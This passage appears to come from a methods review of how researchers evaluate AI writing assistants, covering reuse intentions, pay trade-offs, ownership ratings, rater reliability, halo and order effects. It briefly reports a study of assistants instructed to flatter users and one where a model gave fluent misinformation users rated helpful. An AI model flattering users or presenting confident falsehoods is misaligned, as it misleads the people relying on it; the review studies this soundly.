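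One participant's answers show what a direct comparison can add. This person gave CoWriter 7.00 out of 7 for usability and the ordinary chat 6.50, which looks like a near tie. Yet they rated the mental load at 1.00 for CoWriter and 6.25 for the chat, and chose CoWriter for future use, describing it as "writing with auxiliary wheels". A usability score of 6.50 leaves almost no room for a better system to score higher. (This participant had failed an attention check in both questionnaires. The researchers kept the data after an interview in which the person accurately recalled both systems.)

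### Giving up pay for AI help

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* tested whether people would accept less pay to write the way they preferred. Each of 379 online workers chose between two job offers for writing an essay or story of 200 to 250 words. One paid $3 for writing alone. The other paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing with ChatGPT, which either polished the worker's own text or wrote the first draft.

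The researchers then estimated how the chance of choosing AI help depended on the difference in pay:

P(choose AI) = Φ(a + b·(x − 3))

In this formula, x is the pay for the job with AI, a and b are estimated from the data, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The value of the help is the pay cut at which that probability is one half. For drafting, the probability was one half when the job with AI paid $2.15, so the typical worker would give up $0.85, or 28% of the fee, for the help. For polishing, the typical worker would give up only $0.10.

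Saving time accounts for part of the $0.85. The researchers estimated that an average participant would take 13.7 minutes to write alone and 11.3 minutes with a draft from ChatGPT. At $13.12 an hour, the rate for writing alone, those 2.4 minutes are worth about $0.52. The other $0.33 may reflect a dislike of writing, or the hope of winning a $2 bonus for articles in the top 10% on a topic.

But time savings can't explain why people valued drafting at $1.24 for stories and only $0.45 for essays, since ChatGPT's drafts significantly shortened the work on essays but not on stories. Perhaps people expected to save more time than they did. They chose after watching a two-minute video and before writing anything, so these prices reflect their expectations. To measure willingness to reuse in the same way, a researcher would have to repeat the offer after the session.

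The average also combines writers with opposite preferences. Story writers who were confident in their creative writing valued polishing at an estimated −$0.36, meaning the typical member of this group would want an extra 36 cents to accept it. Less confident story writers would give up $0.43 for the same help. Agreement ratings for "I would use it again" can't show that some people would pay to avoid a feature.

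### Wanting the tool without owning the text

People gave up the most pay for a ChatGPT first draft, the kind of help that left them feeling the least ownership. People who used one also took less pride in their articles than those who wrote alone, and were less willing to accept responsibility if someone criticised the article for deceptive content. People chose their own way of writing, so those who chose a ChatGPT draft may have cared less about the article from the start. The researchers adjusted for pay, writing confidence and familiarity with ChatGPT, but not for how much people cared about the article.

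This pattern is rational. The tenant wants a working boiler, so an assistant that produces an effective letter in two minutes is worth using again even if she feels no attachment to the text. She might refuse to use the same assistant for a wedding speech. If a reuse question doesn't name a task, she has to average her willingness across the two.

The two ratings can also differ in the other direction. The slider in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* made people feel more ownership of a story, but median effort rose from 4 to 20 out of 100 and median frustration from 1 to 6. One participant found it "a bit annoying" but still thought the story felt more like a personal effort. According to the acceptance model, few people would keep a feature that makes the system harder to use unless they also thought it made the system more useful.

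But effort doesn't always put people off. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) had 486 people think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some gave GPT-4.1 a short idea to rewrite, while others answered its questions and developed the idea themselves. Answering questions led to a stronger sense of ownership (5.71 against 5.03 out of 7) and took more mental work (60 against 41 out of 100). It also got the highest average ratings for usefulness, ease and enjoyment on scales from the UTAUT family, although the researchers report no significance tests for those differences.

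Unlike moving a slider 200 times, answering a question about an idea can improve the idea. Still, Maier and colleagues measured the beliefs that are supposed to lead to an intention, not the intention itself, and their participants were writing up ideas rather than longer texts.

In the CoWriter study, participants favoured the same system 11 to 1 on both willingness to reuse and willingness to publish. The totals don't show whether the same 11 people made both choices. A four-line cross-tabulation of the two answers would show more about how they are related than either total does.

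### One session or several weeks

Suppose two writers each use an assistant for an hour and rate their willingness to reuse it 6 out of 7. One enjoyed seeing what it could do, and the other saved half an hour on a report. Three weeks later, the first has forgotten about it and the second uses it daily. Because their ratings were identical, no analysis of those ratings could have predicted this difference, even with a larger sample.

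Novelty can still affect a comparison of two systems if only one of them is new to the writer. All the CoWriter participants had used AI tools before, and the ordinary system copied the usual layout of chat and document. They practiced with each system for 15 minutes, but having the system lead the process was probably still new to them, and some of CoWriter's advantage may be due to that.

Some results of the pay experiment suggest that enthusiasm fades with experience. For essays, people who knew ChatGPT well would give up $0.29 for a draft, compared with $0.80 among those who knew it less well, but for stories the figures were almost equal ($1.22 and $1.31). The researchers also asked people before and after the task how confident they felt about various kinds of writing, the second time assuming the same help as in the task. Those who had received a ChatGPT draft of an essay gained more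 confidence than solo writers about stories, emails and reports, but not about essays. Those who had received a draft of a story gained more about everything except stories. The researchers suggest that people may have lowered their expectations for the task they had tried and kept them high for the rest.

Novelty can also lower a system's ratings, because people need time to learn what it is good for. Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, followed 12 people who used an AI tool in ten sessions over three weeks. The tool led them through seven steps from a technical topic to an opening tweet for general readers. They took about four sessions on average to become familiar with it. After that they rated it 12.1% more useful than before, mainly because they had come to value editing the prompts behind each step. Their sense of ownership also rose.

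A survey after the first session would therefore have underrated this tool. But everyone wrote ten tweets, so nobody could show a loss of interest by not coming back. The study also had no group that practised without AI, and practice at writing such tweets may have made the tool easier to use well.

More recent studies have tested tools outside the laboratory. *PromptCanvas* (2025) tested a workspace for steering a model with on-screen controls, first with 18 people in a laboratory and then with ten people who used a refined version in their daily lives for two weeks. *Rambler in the Wild* (2025) was a diary study of a tool that turns dictation into text. Its participants used it in bed, in vehicles and while walking the dog, for anything from notes on their feelings to a novel in progress. It is hard to learn from a short laboratory session whether people would use a tool in these settings.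 However, participants in a diary study know that the researchers expect entries, and they lose this reason to keep using the tool when the study ends.

Usage logs record what writers did, so they don't depend on writers' predictions. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 166 of the 200 participants with access to AI used it to produce at least a first draft. This shows that most participants were willing to draft with AI when it was available, but only within a single study.

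Records of ongoing use can also be hard to interpret. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that use of language models for documents such as consumer complaints and United Nations press releases rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared, then levelled off from mid to late 2023. The plateau could mean that the same writers kept using the models, that new writers replaced those who stopped, or that AI text became harder to detect.

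To measure reuse, researchers have to follow individuals. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) tracked customer-service workers at Alibaba, who could use or ignore an assistant's suggested replies. The researchers calculated each worker's daily share of chats in which they used a suggestion, with or without edits. Usage varied widely among workers with the same access. The equivalent for a writing assistant would be the share of each person's new documents in which they chose to use it, counted for some months after the researchers stopped asking.

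## Do writers' ratings track the quality of the text?

A writer may go back to an assistant because she believes it improves her texts, and other people can test that belief by reading them. In HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), their 2022 framework for evaluating interactive systems, Lee and colleagues count a reader's verdict as one of eight kinds of evidence. They get eight by combining three distinctions:

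- The target is either the writing process or the finished output.
- The judge is either the person who used the system (first-person) or someone else (third-party).
- The criterion is either quality, meaning how good something is, or preference, meaning how much the judge likes it.

Standard benchmarks measure the quality of the output as judged by a third party. The statement "I enjoyed this writing session" differs in who judges (the writer), what is judged (the session) and by what criterion (enjoyment). So a writer who enjoyed the session and a reader who finds the text poor don't contradict each other. To find out whether writers misjudge quality, a researcher has to ask both people the same question about the same text. Most of the studies below change something besides the judge.

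### Metaphors

Lee and colleagues tested four models that are now long obsolete: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. In one task, 32 crowd workers had ten minutes to write as many sentences as they could that expressed a given metaphor. For "Time is money", one such sentence is "That flat tire cost me an hour." The model offered five suggestions whenever the writer asked. Each worker could repeat the task for up to four metaphors, with a model chosen at random each time.

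Seven other crowd workers judged whether the sentences were apt, specific and easy to picture. Two of them judged each sentence.

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.64 | 4.17 | 4.13 |
| Satisfaction with the sentences (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.14 | 4.33 | 4.40 |
| Ease (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| Willingness to reuse (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
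| Outside judges' overall rating | 78% | 78% | 88% | 84% |

Users found TextDavinci the most helpful and were most satisfied with the sentences they wrote with it, whereas the outside judges preferred the sentences written with Davinci. But none of the differences between models was significant, for users or for judges. The judges' ten-point gap between Davinci and TextDavinci is a little over twice its standard error, which would be significant if these were the only two models, but the researchers' test accounts for all six pairs among the four models. Users rated TextDavinci only 0.04 points more helpful than Davinci, which is too small a difference to count as a disagreement with the judges.

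### Correlations that rest on four points

Lee and colleagues also report that helpfulness and satisfaction had "a strong positive correlation" of 0.95, and that ease and willingness to reuse correlated at 0.74. Anyone can reproduce both figures from the table above. For helpfulness and satisfaction, take each model's distance from the average of the four models on both ratings, and then calculate

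r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 0.0975 / √(0.2139 × 0.0489) = 0.95

The same calculation for ease and reuse gives 0.74. Each correlation therefore describes four models, however many writers filled in the survey.

These correlations are based on only four points each. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a sample of four is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1, so the chance of one at least as strong as 0.74, in either direction, is 26%. For 0.95 the chance is about 5%, but that correlation depends almost entirely on TextBabbage, which scored lowest on both ratings, and it falls to 0.21 when TextBabbage is removed.

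The table covers only four models, too few to establish whether writers' ratings track the quality of the text. Across those models, satisfaction correlates with the outside judges' rating at only 0.29, which fits Lee and colleagues' conclusion that more satisfying experiences may not go with better output. But willingness to reuse correlates with the judges' rating at 0.95, which could support the conclusion that writers return to the models that help them write best.

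Even a reliable correlation across models would be weak evidence about individual writers. Suppose two people use model A. One rates its helpfulness 5 and their satisfaction 3, and the other answers 3 and 5. Two people who use model B answer 4 and 2, and 2 and 4. Model A averages 4 on both questions and model B averages 3 on both, so the averages are perfectly correlated. Yet the correlation among the four people is −0.6, because within each model, the person who found it more helpful was less satisfied.

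### Summaries and crosswords

In HALIE's summarisation task, 39 crowd workers corrected one-sentence summaries of news articles. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful (4.20 out of 5, against 3.40 for TextBabbage) and changed its summaries least. But outside judges preferred TextBabbage's summaries on two of three criteria. They found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, and rated TextBabbage's slightly more relevant.

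The likely reason is that TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the article than the other models did, and a copied sentence can hardly be inconsistent with its source. It may still be a poor starting point for an editor. The two groups also had different tasks, since the outside judges rated the model's original summaries and never saw the users' edited versions. This doesn't show that the users had poor judgement. On the simpler question of how much they had edited, their answers put the four models in the same order as the logs.

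The crossword task comes closer to showing a mistake in people's ratings. About 350 people each spent at least half an hour on one of five puzzles and could consult a model in a chat window.

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Letters correct | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |

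TextDavinci users gave the highest helpfulness ratings in all five puzzles, but they filled in significantly more correct letters in only one and did significantly worse in another. TextBabbage had the second-highest helpfulness rating and the lowest accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent misinformation for help. For example, when one user asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States".

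Their summary, that perceived helpfulness exceeded the gain in accuracy, is a little stronger than the design supports. Everyone had a model to consult, so the study can't show how accurate people would have been without one. Each of the 20 combinations of puzzle and model also had only about 17 people, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected in a single puzzle. The model that people found most helpful also had the best accuracy overall. The puzzle where TextDavinci's users did worse is better evidence of misjudgement than the puzzles where no difference appeared.

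Later research has found similar overconfidence with newer systems. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people performed about 3 points better with AI help but overestimated their performance by about 4 points. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted they would, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. These studies can only suggest what happens when writers judge their own essays, because most writing, unlike a puzzle, has no right answer.

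### Good ideas and ideas of one's own

Maier and colleagues report a correlation across individuals, which HALIE lacks. In their experiment on new uses for car parts, each of the 486 participants rated their ownership of an idea, and four people who had worked in the innovation department of a large car maker independently rated every idea for originality and usefulness.

| Kind of help | Idea quality (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) |
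|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 4.99 |
| The AI made suggestions | 2.78 | 5.24 |
| The AI asked questions | 2.96 | 5.71 |
| The AI rewrote a short idea | 3.11 | 5.03 |

Idea quality and felt ownership correlated at 0.02. Given the sample size, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.07 to 0.11, so the two share at most about 1% of their variance. Differences between the groups don't explain the near-zero correlation, because the correlation within groups, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, is still only about 0.05.

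Ownership correlated strongly, at 0.62, with creative self-efficacy, which participants rated on items such as "I was good at coming up with novel ways to repurpose vehicle features". Although that item is about how well participants had done, self-efficacy correlated at only 0.10 with the experts' ratings of idea quality. Self-efficacy shared 1% of its variance with idea quality, compared with 38% with ownership. People who had done most of the thinking may have had good reason to feel both capable and attached to the idea. But both ratings also came from the same person in the same sitting, and someone in a good mood may rate everything generously.

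The group averages show that quality can change without a matching change in ownership, and vice versa. Having the AI rewrite an idea improved its quality but lowered people's sense of ownership by about a point, while having it ask questions improved quality with a smaller loss of ownership. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, confirmed this. Questions and one-step rewriting each raised quality by about half a standard deviation over working alone, but people who answered questions felt more ownership than those who used one-step rewriting, again by about half a standard deviation.

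These raters judged ideas and had instructions to ignore the writing. Someone could write a very good description of a poor idea for a car sensor.

### Suggesting sentences or paragraphs

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, collected outside ratings of whole texts. They recruited 131 people through a university health system, including staff and patients, and watched over video calls in 2023 as they wrote. Each person wrote three essays of at least 250 words on questions from CoAuthor, in varying order: one alone, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence, and one with GPT-3 suggesting the next paragraph. Two raters scored the essays on how well they answered the question, how concise they were and how well they were argued.

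| Change from writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from outside raters (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writer's satisfaction with the text (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Writer's ownership of the text (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |

With paragraph suggestions, essay quality rose by 3% of the scale's range, while writers' satisfaction fell by 10% of the range and their sense of ownership by 30%. *Who Owns the Text?* found a similar imbalance, with ownership falling by about a point while judged quality changed by less than 0.3.

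The researchers suggest that people value a text partly for the effort they put into it. If so, a paragraph that took little effort is less satisfying even when it is good. They also describe sentence suggestions as more dissatisfying than paragraph suggestions, but the difference between −2.14 and −1.89 is well within the margin of error.

The 0.18-point gain in quality may not be statistically significant, because its published standard error of 0.06 may be too low. The standard error for the loss with sentence suggestions is 0.13, and for the study's other outcomes the two standard errors are nearly equal. If the true figure for the gain is also about 0.13, the gain isn't significant. Most of it came from people who did not write regularly, whose essays improved by 0.53 points, compared with 0.07 for regular writers.

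The wording of the question may explain part of the loss of ownership. As published, the question begins "You collaborated with an AI on this task" and asks about ownership of the result. People who had just written alone had little reason to give less than the top score, and they averaged around 19 out of 20. The satisfaction question starts in much the same way. A neutral question about "the text you just wrote" would have suited all three essays.

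The study also compares averages, so it doesn't show whether writers of better essays were more satisfied than writers of worse ones. A tool can lower everyone's satisfaction by two points without changing who is most satisfied.

### Writers and readers who agree

In the largest recent comparison, writers and readers both preferred the AI's version. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's notes, full text or rating of the proposal, which the writer could edit. In 63% of 4,503 cases, writers preferred the AI version to their own for communicating their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI's. On scales from 0 to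 100, they found the AI versions clearer by 9.5 points, more relevant by 8.7 and more informative by 23.4.

The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph. Leaving them out could have exaggerated the agreement, but the result held when the researchers included them.

Writers and readers agreed about quality, but not about everything else. Readers rated the opinions in the AI versions as more extreme, by 4.5 points, and writers said they would not want an AI to have that effect. Yet just over half of the writers who preferred the AI version said they did so because it reflected their opinion better. Some may have been right, since a clumsy paragraph can make a firm opinion sound half-hearted. Others may have liked the prose so much that they missed a change in what it said. Blind readers can't tell these cases apart because they don't know what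 the writer thinks.

Writers and readers also agreed on average in a much smaller study, *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026). Its 12 participants, whose job is to describe images for readers who can't see them, described figures from human–computer interaction research with and without ChatGPT. They were more confident in the descriptions they wrote with ChatGPT, and 11 experts in the field rated those descriptions higher.

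Writers' ratings can match the quality of the text on average without matching it for particular texts. The 12 writers were describing research outside their own subject, so they may have known that ChatGPT helped without knowing which of their descriptions were good. They could have noticed that it supplied details they would have missed, but been unable to tell whether those details were right.

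### Which ratings should follow quality?

A low correlation with outside ratings is a serious problem for some questionnaire items and no problem at all for others.

| What the writer rates | Should it follow outside ratings of the text? |
|---|---|
| The system's competence | Yes, when similar writers use different systems |
| The system's helpfulness | Only as far as the system improved on what the writer could do alone |
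| The system's understanding | Only if the outside raters know what the writer wanted to say |
| The originality of the text | Yes, if the raters also judge originality |
| Satisfaction with the text | Partly, since writers and readers may want different things from it |
| Felt ownership | No |
| Willingness to reuse | Partly, since effort, price and enjoyment also matter |

Competence ratings should track the quality of the text most closely, because people should write better texts with a more competent system and rate it higher. When the ratings don't match the quality of the work, as with TextBabbage's helpfulness in the crosswords, they probably reflect something else, such as fluency. They can also be affected by the speed at which words appear, which someone reading only the finished text wouldn't see. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people gave slightly higher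 quality ratings to AI text that appeared at a medium pace, regardless of its content.

Ratings of the assistant's competence should also track the quality of the text less closely when the person does most of the writing, because a good columnist will produce a good column even with a poor assistant. When an agent writes the whole report, the user's skill affects the result less, so ratings of the agent and of the report should be closer.

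Better texts can even receive lower helpfulness ratings. Suppose a columnist's work would score 6 out of 7 with or without the assistant, while a beginner's work improves from 3 to 5 with it. The columnist rates the assistant's helpfulness 2 and the beginner rates it 6. Both ratings are accurate, because the assistant improved only the beginner's work. To test helpfulness ratings fairly, researchers need a sample of each person's unaided writing. Dhillon and colleagues collected such samples, but most studies don't.

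Ownership has no such link to quality. A child's first poem is entirely the child's, however weak it is, and the tenant's boiler letter could be excellent because a model, not the tenant, wrote it. If ownership ratings did follow quality closely, writers might be using the item to say that they liked the text. The correlation of 0.02 in the car experiment therefore supports the ownership scale, whereas the 0.10 for self-efficacy is evidence against using people's opinion of their own performance to measure that performance.

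Satisfaction is harder to interpret because writers can be dissatisfied with an assistant for reasons that have little to do with the text. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement and two instructed to flatter. In policy discussions, 200 people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first assistant than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5). Another 198 people got feedback from the same assistants on two emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. This suggests that a more critical assistant can be less pleasant without making the text worse. But the ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks, and contradiction may annoy people more when they are defending a policy opinion, such as one about plastic bags, than when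 they are writing an email to get a refund for headphones.

### Errors in outside ratings

An outside rating is also a measurement, and often a noisy one. The four car experts' average ratings had a reliability of 0.60. Running the formula for Cronbach's alpha backwards gives the reliability of a single expert:

0.60 / (4 − 3 × 0.60) = 0.27

It would have taken about 11 such experts to reach a reliability of 0.80. In HALIE, two people judged each metaphor. If they were as consistent as the car experts, their reliability would be only about 0.43.

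Noise of this kind hides real agreement. Even if writers' own ratings contained no error, we would expect their correlation with a single expert's ratings to be at most √0.27, or 0.52. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then correspond to 0.30 / 0.52 = 0.58 with perfectly reliable judges. Researchers who find that writers and one reader disagree should therefore check how well two readers agree. However, noise doesn't explain the weak correlation between ownership and idea quality, because correcting 0.02 for the unreliability of both measures raises it only to 0.03.

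Adding raters does not remove errors they all share. More judges would still have found TextBabbage's copied sentences consistent with the articles. A hundred strangers could call the boiler letter persuasive without knowing it gives the wrong date for the breakdown, an error the tenant would notice at once.

Language models are cheap and consistent graders, but they may share errors too. In Naveed and Fain's study, GPT-5.6-Sol was the only grader of the emails. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) used both ChatGPT and human graders to score captions that people had written. It kept the two sets of scores as separate measures of quality because there was no ground truth to show which was right. Averaging the scores would have hidden any disagreement between them.

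## How far can these survey measures be trusted?

Researchers can estimate the error in outside readers' ratings by comparing readers with one another. A writer's own ratings are harder to check, because only she can report how the text feels to her and most questionnaires ask her only once. Cox and colleagues reviewed 173 evaluations of creativity support tools from 2015 to 2024. Among these studies, 84 used ad hoc usability items, 50 used all or part of the Creativity Support Index, and 34 had people rate the quality of their own work. Cox and colleagues found no validated measure of ownership or agency in any of the studies.

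The review covers drawing, music and design as well as writing, and includes only papers from one computing library. It may also understate the problem, since Cox and colleagues dropped 62 of the remaining 235 papers in the final stage, some because the papers described their ad hoc measures too vaguely to analyse.

The lack of a good scale only partly explains why researchers write their own survey items. They did so in most studies of usability, even though a standard ten-item scale was available, but in only one of the 15 studies that measured engagement, flow or immersion. Few studies could test whether people misjudge their own work. Of the 74 studies with human ratings of quality, 34 had ratings from the people who made the work and 48 had ratings from outsiders, so only about eight can have collected both.

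### Random error in single items

A writer who rates her ownership of a letter at 5 might have chosen 4 on another day. Averaging several items partly cancels out this random error, but a single-item score keeps all of it. Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. As with the ratings of understanding and autonomy, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this.

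In CoAuthor, the ownership item correlated at 0.30 with the share of text the writer typed. If the item's reliability is 0.6 and the log records typed share exactly, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.6 × 1) = 0.39. Typed share would then account for still only 15% of the variance in ownership, compared with 9% before the correction.

The reliability of 0.6 is an assumption. A reliability of 0.4 would give a corrected correlation of 0.47, and 0.8 would give 0.34. The correction also widens the confidence interval. If each CoAuthor writer had written only one story, the interval would go from 0.05 to 0.52 before correction to 0.06 to 0.67 after it.

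Some evidence suggests that a reliability of 0.6 is reasonable for a single item. *Cognitive load scale for AI-assisted L2 writing* (Yao and Fan, 2025) developed an 18-item measure of the mental effort of writing in a second language with AI. Among 305 students, the total score correlated at 0.72 with a single question about overall effort. A correlation corrected for measurement error can't exceed 1, so with an alpha of 0.94 for the full scale, the single item's reliability must be at least 0.72² / 0.94 = 0.55. This assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when students answer both in one sitting. Effort may also be easier to judge than ownership.

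Short questionnaires can still be a good choice, because people who face forty statements get tired and start ticking the same number down the page, so extra items can add error. In 2007, the marketing researchers Lars Bergkvist and John Rossiter argued that one item is enough when people agree on what they are rating and on what the question means. "The accept button was easy to find" meets that standard. "This letter is mine" does not, because people disagree about what makes a letter theirs, even though the letter itself is a concrete object. In Bergkvist and Rossiter's study of advertisements, single items predicted attitudes as well as longer scales did, but later research by Adamantios Diamantopoulos and colleagues found that longer scales usually predict better.

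Single items are also practical to ask repeatedly. *Authorship Drift* could hardly have given writers two ten-item scales before every request to the model. If a writer answers an item with a reliability of 0.6 on four occasions, the average of her answers has a reliability of 4 × 0.6 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 0.86, provided that her feeling stays the same and the errors are unrelated. Researchers who have room for only one ownership item could at least ask some participants a second, differently worded one to find out how reliable the first is.

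### One impression behind every answer

In the halo effect, a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. A writer who enjoyed the session may rate the assistant as competent, creative and understanding without considering each separately.

In the studies by Attig and colleagues, ratings of an agent's cooperativity correlated strongly with ratings of its competence and, at 0.57 on average, its warmth. Some of this overlap is probably real, since an agent that responds well to guidance is likely to be capable too. The results for one of their four fact-checking chatbots, which did not help with the facts at all, suggest a halo effect more strongly. Its cooperativity ratings correlated at 0.68 with warmth and 0.66 with usefulness, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 for a version that helped and also added sources. That one obvious failure may have influenced all of people's ratings.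 But if their ratings of the failed chatbot were also more spread out, that alone would raise the correlations.

Questions about particular events are less prone to the halo effect than questions about general qualities. "Did it change anything you had asked it to leave alone?" is harder to answer from a general feeling about the assistant than "It was competent." Researchers can also test for the effect by planting the same small number of spelling mistakes in each writer's suggestions and asking how accurate the spelling was. If the writers who liked the assistant best rate the spelling as most accurate, their liking has probably affected their judgement.

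### Two ratings from the same person

Two ratings can also correlate because people bring the same answering habits to both. Some people agree with most statements, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Many studies are open to this problem. *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, for example, had participants rate their ownership, agency and flow and the creativity of the artwork on the same seven-point scale, then linked these ratings in a causal chain.

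In the experiment by Maier and colleagues on new uses for car parts, ownership correlated at 0.62 with people's confidence in their own creativity and at 0.02 with experts' ratings of the ideas. Other correlations suggest that little of the 0.62 arose because people rated both ownership and confidence themselves. They also rated the system's usefulness, its ease of use and their enjoyment, which correlated with ownership at only −0.11, 0.13 and 0.02. A habit of agreeing with everything should have raised those correlations too.

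One common adjustment treats a correlation that ought to be near zero as an estimate of the shared method:

adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)

With m set to 0.13, the highest of the three values, the adjusted correlation is (0.62 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.56. Most of the correlation remains, so people who felt creative probably did feel more attached to their ideas.

Pooling people from different conditions can also inflate a correlation. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read one of three accounts of a legal decision. The larger the AI's role in the account, the less authority the human reviewer had. Readers' ratings of the reviewer's ownership of the decision and control over it correlated at 0.808. Among people who read the same account, the correlation was only about 0.61, judging from the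 published averages and standard deviations. The rest came from differences between the accounts, which shifted both ratings together. Liu and Li also warn that the control questions largely repeat what the accounts had told people.

Studies of co-writing should therefore report correlations within each condition as well as across all of them. Better still, they can take one of the two correlated measures from a log or an outside reader.

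### Pleasing the researcher

Participants often work out which result the researcher is hoping for, and may lean towards it. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this tendency in 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and mentioned that one used her new video player. Of 200 people, 103 preferred the phone with her player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, so those with a preference favoured hers by 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer with a translator spoke to rickshaw drivers, the ratio was 5 to 1.

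In the second experiment, only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the visibly worse of two videos when the interviewer had no connection with either phone, but 27 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer presented it as hers. That rise is far too large to be chance. It doesn't show that drivers reliably preferred the worse video when she presented it as hers, because 19 still chose the better one and a margin of 27 to 19 could be chance.

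Many participants seem to have believed what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's player for "a better frame rate". The detailed reasons that participants give in an interview for preferring a system are therefore weak evidence that the preference comes from the system itself.

Most co-writing studies are more like the interviews with university students, whose social position was close to the interviewers'. Those students favoured the interviewer's phone by 49 to 25, or about 2 to 1. In the CoWriter study, 11 of the 12 writers with a preference chose the researchers' system for their next task. At least 11 would choose it about 5% of the time if a similar 2-to-1 bias were the only influence, compared with 0.3% of the time if they chose at random. CoWriter's lead probably reflects a real preference, but the evidence is weaker if participants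 guessed whose system it was. Online studies have no interviewer to please, so the bias may be smaller there.

Dell and colleagues advise researchers to distance themselves from the design they are testing, to ask for facts rather than opinions, and to check answers against other kinds of evidence. Dell and colleagues' first experiment could also be adapted as a control. Some participants would use the same writing assistant twice, under two names, and be told that one is new. The difference between their two ratings would show how much being told this biases ratings in that study.

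### Order and contrast

People who use two systems get better at the task, or get tired, and they judge the second system against the first. Researchers usually address this by varying the order. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), 62 students thought up uses for objects under three conditions, in random order: with a person, with GPT-4 and with a fixed list of ideas. Each student also took a short solo test as a baseline.

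Varying the order in which writers use the assistants spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly, but writers still judge the second assistant against the first. For example, writers who start with a plain assistant might rate it 5 and then rate an advanced one 6. Those who start with the advanced assistant might also rate it 6, but then rate the plain one 3 because it disappoints them by comparison. Averaged over both orders, the advanced assistant leads by 6 to 4. In the first sessions alone, it leads by 6 to 5. Both results are useful, since the smaller gap is closer to the experience of someone who has only one assistant, and the larger gap to that of someone switching between two. Researchers should report the first sessions separately, although this halves the data and means they can no longer compare each writer's ratings of the two assistants.

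Some items build a comparison into the scale. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), people rate how an AI system affects their ownership, control and authorship from 1 (diminished) through 3 (preserved) to 5 (augmented), with separate ratings for their idea, style, process and finished work. But a 3 could mean that they felt as much ownership as when working alone, or as much as with their usual AI tool. Naming the comparison in the question would remove this ambiguity.

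### Counting sessions as people

Treating CoAuthor's repeated sessions as independent makes its averages look more precise than they are and can produce false positives. Suppose a researcher randomly divides CoAuthor's writers into two groups and treats both identically. If ratings vary between writers as much as behaviour did in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, the true standard error is about √(1 + 23 × 0.47) = 3.4 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate would then have a rate of about 57%.

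The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings before comparing groups. *CommSketch* (2026), a study of people who design by talking and sketching with an AI, analyses its questionnaires this way. A multilevel model uses more of the data because it estimates differences between people separately from changes within each person.

### Standards that rise with the technology

In CoAuthor, writers gave GPT-3 average ratings of 5.3 to 5.7 out of 7 for understanding them. In the MindCopilot study four years later, writers rated how well an assistant built on GPT-5.1 matched what they were trying to express. It averaged 3.1 when it responded only to requests and 5.1 in its best version. Taken at face value, these ratings would mean that GPT-3 understood writers better than the GPT-5.1 assistant did.

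The two studies differed in their questions, scale labels, interfaces and participants, and any of these could affect the scores. Even with identical questionnaires, the scores would not be comparable, because people judge a system partly by what they expect. Writers in 2022 could be pleasantly surprised by a relevant next sentence, but by 2026 they had used assistants that could draft a whole report, and an irrelevant sentence annoyed them.

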